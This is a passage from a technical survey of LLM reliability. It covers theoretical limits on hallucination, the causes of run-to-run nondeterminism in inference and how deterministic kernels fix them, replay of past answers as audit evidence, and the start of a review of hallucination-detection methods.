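Model A is wrong about prompt 1, model B about prompt 2 and model C about prompt 3. The list can be infinite and can include every model at every stage of its training, so more training cannot make a model error-free.

A variation of this argument shows that each model is wrong about infinitely many prompts. Suppose answers can be any text, and define the truth for each prompt as an answer that differs from those of all the models up to that point in the list. For prompt 3, the truth must differ from the answers of models A, B and C. Model A is then wrong about every prompt, model B about every prompt from the second onwards, and so on. Xu and colleagues conclude that an LLM cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its work. Combining several LLMs cannot eliminate them either, because the combination is itself a computable function.

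The proof's weakness is that this truth depends on the models' answers rather than on facts about the world. The proof shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but customers only need a model to be right in the actual one.

Some other examples are less contrived. Xu and colleagues point to tasks that take too long, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. At 50 letters there are about 10^15 strings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case, so any LLM forced to say yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could correct those answers with a lookup table and so solve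 the halting problem. Programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate, but the proof does not show that the programs they ask about are among those an LLM must get wrong.

Mohsin and colleagues also offer a proof that diagonalisation gives infinitely many errors, but it contains a mistake. It assigns prompt k to model number k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. Xu and colleagues' version does not have this problem.

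### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The main reply comes from Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal argument, but point out that an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. Suppose customers send prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every prompt after the 20th makes infinitely many errors, but customers would see an error only about once in a million prompts.

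Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, whatever the truth is, some training method can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level. Their proof uses a simple program called Rote Memorizer, which stores each training prompt with its answer and returns a blank for any other prompt. As the training data grow, unstored prompts become rarer, so the error rate falls even if every blank counts as an error.

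The theorem holds only if the training answers are acceptable and the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training prompts. A supplier might be able to check the first condition, but customers can break the second at any time by asking about something new.

The amount of data needed can also be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible prompts of 20 characters, and Rote Memorizer may need to see nearly all of them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, the data required by even the best method grows exponentially with prompt length in the worst case. They think real models need less because real language has structure, but the theorem does not establish how much less.

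Suzuki and colleagues argue that errors in today's products come from the data or the algorithm, which is a strong reply to anyone who attributes them to diagonalisation. Their argument is not evidence that a particular product has a low error rate, and they acknowledge that whether a very small risk is acceptable can depend on the application.

### How much a system can answer if it may abstain

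A model that always abstains makes no errors, as Xu and colleagues also concede, so the interesting question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) applies a classical result from logic to this question.

Some statements about whole numbers follow from the standard axioms, some contradict them, and some do neither. An ideal assistant would answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and could abstain on the rest. Imamura shows that no computable system that always finishes can do this. If one existed, the statements it answered "yes" to would form a computable set that included everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians had proved by 1958 that no such set exists.

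A program could search through all possible proofs and answer when it finds a proof or a refutation of a given statement. If the axioms are consistent, it will never call a provable statement false or a refutable one true. But if the statement is neither provable nor refutable, the search never ends. There is no general rule for when the program should give up, so an assistant that must always reply in finite time and never be wrong will sometimes abstain on questions that have a settled answer.

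The limit does not apply in simpler domains. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, meaning that a single algorithm can settle every question in it. That algorithm may be extremely slow, and Imamura notes that its existence does not show whether an actual LLM will answer correctly. A shop's returns policy is simpler still, because it covers a finite list of products and dates.

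### Limited memory

A model that has seen every relevant fact may still not have room to store them all. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare this problem to a Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item is on a list. A Bloom filter saves memory by not storing the items themselves. It correctly identifies every item on the list, but it also accepts some items that are not on it.

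Guo and Li study patternless facts in a closed world, where anything outside the training data counts as false. The model could therefore avoid hallucinating by recognising the facts it was trained on and rejecting everything else. If facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements and the model must recognise every one, it needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact to keep the share of falsehoods it accepts down to ε. It needs less if it may forget some facts. Their formula gives these minimums:

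| Falsehoods accepted | Bits per fact, recognising all facts | Bits per fact, forgetting half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Reaching exactly zero errors would require unlimited memory per fact as the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit. In a finite domain, a supplier can always store the full list of facts. Storing a random string of 15 letters, for instance, takes about 71 bits.

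Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory, the most memory-efficient solution is to give all facts the same high confidence and to give a fraction of falsehoods exactly that confidence too. This holds at least when the standard log-loss measures the errors. A developer therefore cannot use a confidence cut-off to filter out these falsehoods without removing the facts as well.

They tested this by training very small models, with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), to recognise 15,145 random strings. The models did score some false strings as high as the real ones. The same happened when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 ID numbers or ISBNs. In these runs, the model stored 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rate.

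It is less clear how much this matters for the largest models, which have far more memory. Guo and Li argue that a model must divide its memory between patternless facts and the language and reasoning skills that do more to improve its training score. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much memory a leading commercial model uses for such facts.

### New statements and the risk of error

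Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucinations in the setting of Kalai and Vempala. They say a model "innovates" if it has any chance of producing a statement that is not in its training data. Since all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove it is very likely that a model that innovates also hallucinates.

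In the proof, K is the maximum number of true statements and U is the number of statements missing from the training data. By assumption, all missing statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are, so any missing statement that the model might produce is true with a probability of at most K/U. If K is 1,000 and U is one million, a model that innovates has at least a 99.9% chance of being one that hallucinates.

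Das and Srivastava also give a lower bound on the rate of false output. In the same example, there is at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the model's new output is false. In that case, if 10% of its output is new, at least 9.8% of its total output is false. Collecting more data does not change this as long as the model keeps producing new output at the same rate and the missing statements still greatly outnumber the truths.

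These figures depend heavily on the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. That assumption is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also point out that feedback on whether outputs are true may reduce hallucinations without stopping innovation.

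Research on "language generation in the limit" reaches a more optimistic result by allowing for patterns. As Das and Srivastava describe it, Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked in 2024 whether a learner that sees example after example from an unknown language, with no feedback on its own errors, can eventually produce only new, valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can, even though it may never be able to identify the language.

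A learner can do this by being cautious. Suppose it has seen 4, 8 and 20, and knows that the language is either the even numbers or the multiples of four. If it produces only new multiples of four, such as 12 and 16, it will be right either way. But if the language is the even numbers, it will never produce 2 or 6. Kalai and colleagues cite later work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss some valid output. These results describe what happens eventually, and do not give an error rate for a model that has seen a fixed amount of data.

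### Documents and tools

Most of these theorems concern a model that answers from what it learned in training, without documents or tools. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about individual LLMs does not apply to a system that receives outside information about the truth. A model with a fixed database is still a computable function, so one could define another truth that contradicts its answers. But a retailer wants answers that match its written policy, and the database can contain that policy.

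The other limits also weaken. Guo and Li note that memory is no longer the bottleneck when a model can look facts up. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a program that can detect the mismatch can also filter out the answer.

That last condition is hard to meet in fields such as law and research, where HalluHard found many unsupported claims even with web search. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with miscalculations, and that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

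### Which guarantees the theorems affect

| Result | When it applies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen once | A calibrated base model produces patternless facts from memory | An error rate well below the share of facts seen once |
| Diagonal argument | One system must answer every prompt, whatever the truth may be | A universal per-output guarantee |
| Halting problem | A system must say yes or no about any computer program | A per-output guarantee for that task |
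| Inseparability | A system may abstain, but must answer every provable or refutable statement | A per-output guarantee with full coverage |
| Memory limit | A model has few bits of memory for each patternless fact | A very low error rate, unless the model also forgets facts |
| Innovation | A model produces new statements and has no clue which are true | A per-output guarantee and, usually, a low error rate for new statements |

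Most of these results rule out a per-output guarantee for a system that must answer every question. None rules out a low error rate in a bounded domain, and none affects a process guarantee, because a supplier can run tests and keep records however often the model is wrong.

In a small domain, even a per-output guarantee is possible. If the retailer sells 200 products, a conventional program could look up each return deadline and insert it into a fixed sentence, and staff could check all 200 answers in advance. An LLM that words its own replies to any question a customer might ask is much harder to check. The theorems do not rule out its meeting a limit of 10 wrong deadlines in 1,000 enquiries, but they do not show that it will, so the supplier would have to support a promise to meet that limit with measurements.

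## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Some of the variation between an LLM's runs is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. The rest comes from how computers round numbers, from changes to the model and, for systems that use tools, from changes in the outside world.

### Deliberate sampling

A fixed seed should make the random draws repeatable, but the usual routine for drawing tokens can give different results when a busy server processes several requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix in SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs. For each request, SGLang feeds the seed into a fixed scrambling formula to produce a random number for each candidate token. It adds these numbers to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel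 distribution, which gives each token exactly its intended chance of being chosen. The same scores and seed then always produce the same token, at any temperature.

This only works if the scores themselves are the same on every run, and often they are not quite.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a widely cited post of September 2025 from an AI company, explains the consequences with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer can only store 1,250. Because every addition may lose something, the total can depend on the order:

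(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is so small next to 10^20. Less extreme numbers have the same problem. The Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true answer of zero.

An LLM performs very many additions for each token, and how far the resulting scores shift between runs depends on the number format. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured this shift by running the same text alone and in a group of 32. It compared bfloat16, a common format for running LLMs, with the more precise float16 and float32. The three formats store 7, 10 and 23 binary digits of a number's fractional part, respectively. The smallest observed shift was 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, and 8,192 times larger in float16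 than in float32. These ratios are exactly what the 3 and 13 extra digits would predict (2^3 and 2^13). In float32, none of 32,640 predictions changed, but this format needs about twice the memory and computation of the other two.

### Other customers' requests

LLMs run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. Generating text hardly ever requires the GPU to add the cores' results in the order they arrive, although this is a popular explanation for variation. Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

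The Lab traces most of the variation to batching instead. Servers process several customers' requests together because this is much more efficient than handling them one by one. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide the work according to batch size. A kernel adding up 500 rows of numbers can give each core whole rows. If there is only one row, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits the row into pieces, adds up each piece on a different core and combines the subtotals. Both methods are valid, but they add the numbers in a different order and so can round differently.

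The server would return the same answers again if all customers sent exactly the same requests at the same moments. But each customer controls only their own requests, so to them the results vary unpredictably. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang with its standard settings, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%) changed.

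Besides batching, the number and type of GPUs can change responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Servers may also process a long prompt in several chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Both practices can also change the order in which numbers are added.

Researchers disagree about whether larger batches increase the variation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that variation increased as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests, for every model and processor they tested. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had almost no effect between 2 and 64 requests, but that text length had a large effect. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the scores in about 54% of predictions, and batches of 32 shifted none. With 512 tokens,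 no batch size made any difference. Both groups could be right, because they used different models and measured variation differently.

Because repeatability can vary with text length, a supplier's test results may not apply to the texts its customers send. A supplier that happened to test at 512 tokens could truthfully report perfect repeatability, but customers who sent slightly shorter texts would not get it. A useful test should cover the lengths and loads expected in real use.

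### How a near-tie changes the rest of an answer

Most rounding differences don't change which token is most likely, but even a tiny one can when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A tiny shift can make "butter" more likely than "eggs". Greedy decoding then chooses "butter", and the model generates every later token from a different text.

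Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities change when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. They asked four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters each question 50 times, in batches with other questions, on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei processor. They recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step and stopped when the answers diverged. About 90% of the probabilities barely changed. The largest changes affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

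The softmax formula explains this. With only two candidates, the probability of one of them is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is its score minus the other's. Suppose rounding raises d by 0.1. A probability of 0.50 rises to 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only rises to 0.991. The scores moved by similar amounts everywhere, and softmax amplified the movement where the candidates were close. The pattern was much the same for all the models and processors, although each test used a single processor, and larger models usually need several.

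Thinking Machines Lab showed how near-ties can change a whole answer. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with the temperature at zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". These are consistent, since Queens is part of New York City, but the texts later diverged in other ways.

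Once two answers to the same prompt differ, they rarely go back to matching. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most had almost no run of matching tokens after it.

Even a low rate of changed tokens can affect many answers, because each answer contains many tokens. In one test of a small Qwen model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the most likely token in 62 of 32,640 predictions, or 0.19%. In all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. In a later test with maths problems, batching changed 197 tokens across 256 answers that averaged 119 tokens, a rate of about 0.65%. If each token had an independent 0.65% chance of changing, 54% of answers would contain at least one change, which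 is close to the measured 53.8%.

They then tried to train the model to have fewer near-ties by adding a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the top two scores were closer than a set margin. The margin was twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts they had measured. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this produced 35% fewer changed tokens and cut the share of answers that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap between scores as before, because the training did not affect the hardware's rounding. A model trained on maths was no more repeatable on programming tasks. The method may reduce the overhead of other remedies, but a supplier could not use it to promise that two runs will match.

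Variation can also affect accuracy. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which scores on the same test differed by double-digit percentages between runs at a temperature of zero.

### Model updates and changing surroundings

A supplier may also replace the model without changing its name. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI has warned customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and has offered a "system fingerprint" with each response to help them spot changes in its systems.

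When a model's answers change, customers usually can't tell why. Ryosuke Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to assess documents on two consecutive days. On each day, each prompt led to the same verdict in all five runs. But one or two verdicts, depending on the Google service, differed between the days, even though the model's identifier stayed the same. The cause could have been a new model version, different hardware or different software, and nothing visible to a customer would show which.

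Agents, which use an LLM to take actions through other software, have more sources of variation. Hydari and Iqbal sort these sources by where they enter the system. The table applies their scheme to an assistant that handles refunds.

| What varies | Example | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The assistant escalates the case instead of looking up the order | The same model, context and random-number state |
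| Numerical results | A near-tie between two actions flips | Control over hardware, software and batching |
| Context | A search returns a newer version of the refund policy | A copy of everything the model received |
| Control software | A lookup times out and the software tries again | The same software version, rules and timing |
| Tools and surroundings | The parcel has arrived since the last run | Recorded tool results, or a snapshot of the database |

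A seed only controls the random draws. Even if an agent's model is perfectly repeatable, the agent can act differently on two runs because a web page or database has changed. Often it should act differently, since the right decision about the refund may change once the parcel has arrived.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

An operator can remove the effects of batching by running one request at a time, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels for three kinds of operation to be batch-invariant, so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch.

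- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers inside the model. The kernel gives each row to a single core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- **Matrix multiplication** does most of the work. The Lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.
- **Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens, so a long text means a long sum. Standard kernels divide it into however many pieces will keep the GPU busy. For 1,000 stored tokens, that might mean four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number at another. The Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

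With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The Lab measured the slowdown separately on a smaller model. A batch of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention kernel.

LMSYS built on these kernels to give SGLang a deterministic mode. In one test, 50 trials with standard settings produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. The new mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

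All requests in a batch have to use the slower kernels, even if only one customer needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this. It adapts speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast process drafts several tokens and a more reliable one checks them. For a request marked as deterministic, it works as follows:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, so the first token of the answer is repeatable.
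2. It generates a group of further tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is running.
3. It runs those tokens through the model again in a block of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same size, so this check gives the same result every time.
4. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If one doesn't match, the server replaces it with the token from the check, discards everything after it and continues from there.
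5. The server also replaces the stored calculations for these tokens with those from the check, so that small differences can't affect later tokens.

Ten ordinary requests ran at a combined 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh had to be deterministic, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of the requests, and the total fell to 415, compared with 911 for LLM-42. Even when every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads. These tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

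Two later systems keep more of the standard kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes, because most kernels treat a token the same way wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the variation comes from the software that chooses between kernels, so Detent fixes those choices in advance for each type of workload. With two open models, each running on four GPUs, Xin and colleagues measured 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another open-source program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal.

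That range is much worse than the 34% slowdown LMSYS measured with a smaller model on one GPU. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the model, hardware and workload, so a buyer should ask for measurements on a system like its own. Detent's results suggest that speed could soon stop being a serious objection.

### Which systems offer repeatable answers

Organisations that run open models themselves have the most options for making answers repeatable. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists models its developers have tested, including versions of DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The feature is in beta and supports recent NVIDIA GPUs and some from AMD and Intel. A separate vLLM page covers Huawei's Ascend processors. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page, its deterministic mode also works with random sampling. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels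 that DeepSeek built for its V4 model, but this does not show that DeepSeek's public service returns repeatable answers.

Selecting a deterministic mode does not guarantee deterministic output. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define an LLM system as deterministic if the same prompt and random-number state always produce exactly the same scores, for a fixed model and configuration. They varied the batch, how the prompt was divided and how stored results were reused. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes failed some comparisons of every kind. One vLLM setup failed 103 of the 296 comparisons that varied only the batch. Scores can differ without changing the text, so this test is stricter than most customers need.

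Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also comes with machine-checked proofs that scheduling, batching and stored results cannot affect a request's scores. These proofs are useful to an assessor because they cover combinations of requests that nobody tested, but they assume that some components are correct, including the compiler that translates the kernels for the GPU. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic ones.

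Customers of commercial services have far less control. In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, making 14 deployments. He wrote 70 prompts from public US documents about blood glucose meters. Each prompt asked whether a device met a given requirement, and the model had to return a verdict, a reason and supporting quotations. Suzuki sent each prompt five times on each of two days, with temperature and seed set to 0 wherever the service accepted them.

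No deployment returned identical output for every prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. The table gives first-day results for some of them and for an open model on Suzuki's own server.

| Model and route | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, own server | 0 of 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
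| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The evidence often changed even when the verdict did not, which matters to an expert who has to check the evidence. The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 also show that a certificate naming only the model would not identify what the assessor tested.

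Much of this variation probably comes from deliberate sampling. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and the four from Google accept the setting but ignore it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero on both routes, so the test can't show how much rounding contributed for the other models. The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, since by Suzuki's calculation five identical runs of a prompt rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

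Suzuki ran a cleaner comparison on his own server. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on and eight senders working at once, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. With the mode off and everything else unchanged, the text varied for 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied for 5. The run took 18% longer with the mode on. Suzuki's company built the document-checking system that uses this server, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results.

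### The case against repeatable output

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making LLMs deterministic. It says that an LLM assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, and that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides information. A model may look reliable on a standard prompt even though it would often fail on a paraphrase. Some techniques also depend on variety. In self-consistency, for example, a model solves a problem several times and takes the most common answer, which does not help if every attempt is the same.

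The paper's safety argument is the most relevant to certification. Dangerous outputs may be rare, so an assessor who runs each prompt once is likely to miss them. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing harmful advice, a single run will miss it 99% of the time, but 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. According to the paper, a prompt that defeats a deterministic model's safeguards once will defeat them every time.

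These are good reasons to test with many samples and objections to greedy decoding and to using a single seed, but they are not objections to repeatability. With seeded sampling, an assessor can run a prompt with 300 different seeds, see the range of answers and give the supplier any seed that produced a harmful one. A service can also use a new seed for each request and record it, so that the same attack will not necessarily work every time but investigators can still reproduce a successful one.

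*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits, but objects to making them the default goal. Gond and colleagues take a similar view, and LLM-42 leaves determinism off unless a request specifies it. Suzuki replies on behalf of auditors that statistical consistency is enough for questions about a population, but each recorded judgment is a decision based on a single answer, so an auditor who needs to know why a particular device passed can't rely on an average.

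### Replay as evidence

Suppose a customer complains that the retailer's assistant stated a 60-day return period, but the supplier's log records 30 days. If the system is repeatable, an investigator could restore the same model and settings, enter the saved prompt, policy text and seed, and compare the new answer with the log. An answer of "60 days" would mean that something is wrong with the log or the saved inputs, while "30 days" would mean that the log is at least consistent with what the system would have produced.

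The replay would not settle the dispute, because it cannot show that the saved prompt is what the customer typed. A dishonest supplier could also try different seeds until one produced "30 days" and record that one. The parties need records that nobody can change afterwards without being detected. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that records a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) of each prompt and response. Its developers chose this approach because AI providers do not guarantee identical output. Hashes work with any commercial service, but they don't show whether the system would give the same answer again. By default the tool doesn't store the full text, so the hash is useful only if someone else has kept the disputed answer.

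Unlike stored records, replay also lets the supplier rerun every past case after changing a document, a prompt or the model, and list exactly which answers changed. With a system that varies between runs, a single changed answer could be due to chance. Suzuki tried this by moving his system to a different type of GPU. The verdict changed in 34 of 776 cases, and in 30 of those the model had received exactly the same prompt. The system's results were repeatable on each type of GPU but not between the two types.

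A replay must therefore use the same type of hardware and the same software settings. When Suzuki changed how much prompt text the server processed at once, outputs varied again if several requests ran together. He also notes that manufacturers must keep technical records on medical devices for at least ten years, but a GPU model may become unavailable sooner, leaving only the stored outputs.

For agents, the records must also include the intermediate steps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of a system that develops financial strategies. When another LLM searched files that were organised by stage and linked to each other, it found all the requested evidence, and the decisions in all 44 runs could be reconstructed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were unorganised and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no run could be reconstructed in either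 case. The reconstruction used the saved output of the LLM that judged each strategy and repeated only the conventional calculations around it. An operator can therefore make an agent's decisions traceable even if its model's output is not repeatable.

A supplier might offer something weaker than exact replay. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes three levels of commitment: full reproducibility, a minimum similarity between the original and the replay, or no commitment. The minimum similarity would be 0.98 for computer code but only 0.10 for prose, where 1 presumably means identical text. The prose threshold is too low to be useful, because outputs from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.114, so a replay on a different model could pass.

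Reproducing an answer exactly does not show that it is correct, and Qin and colleagues make the same point about their definition of determinism. A repeatable error is easier to investigate and fix, but the customer has still received a false answer.

Repeatability also doesn't extend to reworded questions, as Riasat's gene lists showed. A deterministic assistant may consistently answer 30 days to "How long do I have to return this?" and 60 to "What's the return period?" Sending the same 1,000 questions to a deterministic system again won't improve an assessor's estimate of its error rate, since the answers will be the same. The second test needs new questions, worded the way customers would ask them.

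## Tests of methods for detecting hallucinations

A supplier that cannot prevent every hallucination may be able to detect many of them, and then withhold the answer, add a warning or ask a person to check it. The five main types of detector differ in what they examine and how much access to the model they need.

| Family | What it examines | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | Whether the model gives the same answer when asked again | The text of several answers |
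| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured some tokens over others | Probabilities, which some services withhold |
| Probes | Activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token | The inside of a model |
| Entailment checks | Whether a source supports each claim | The answer and the source |
| Model judges | Whatever the instructions tell a second model to look for | The answer, and any evidence the judge should use |

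Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score. Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs for flagging an answer, so it does not show how many errors the detector will miss at the cut-off an operator chooses.

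### Agreement between repeated samples

A model with little basis for an answer will often give a different one when asked again. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this to detect hallucinations from text alone. It samples more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. On 238 passages generated by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, it outperformed the other methods compared. Its most accurate version uses an LLM for every check, which takes a lot of computation. Because it scores whole sentences, it also cannot separate the true parts of a sentence from the false ones.

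Simple comparisons of wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
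3. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, which measures how widely the answers are spread among them.

In the simplest version, p_c is the share of answers in cluster c, and

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose a lawyer's assistant answers the same question ten times. Six answers cite *Hartwell*, three cite a second case and one cites a third. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

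where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different cases would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers cited *Hartwell*, the entropy would be zero, exactly as it would be for ten correct answers.

This version of semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights the answers by their probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

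Clustering can treat compatible answers as conflicting, as it did when some answers dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and others to "1 October 1998". Some questions also have several valid answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how many people sit on a criminal jury, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

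### Token probabilities and probes

Token probabilities can provide a signal from a single answer. When a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, the entropy at that point is high. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine an answer's average token entropy with its highest:

score = √(F(average) × F(highest))

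One score for detecting hallucinations compares the entropy of an answer's tokens with that of tokens in a reference set of sound answers. It is the geometric mean of the share of reference tokens with entropy no higher than the answer's average and the share with entropy no higher than the answer's maximum. If those shares are 70% and 99%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.83. In tests with ten models and eight sets of questions, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples.

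Villani and colleagues also prove that the test's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent, which they accept is not strictly true. It also assumes that hallucinated text has higher entropy than sound text, so it does not cover errors that the model generates with high confidence.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. For each token, the simplest probe calculates

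p = σ(w · h + b)

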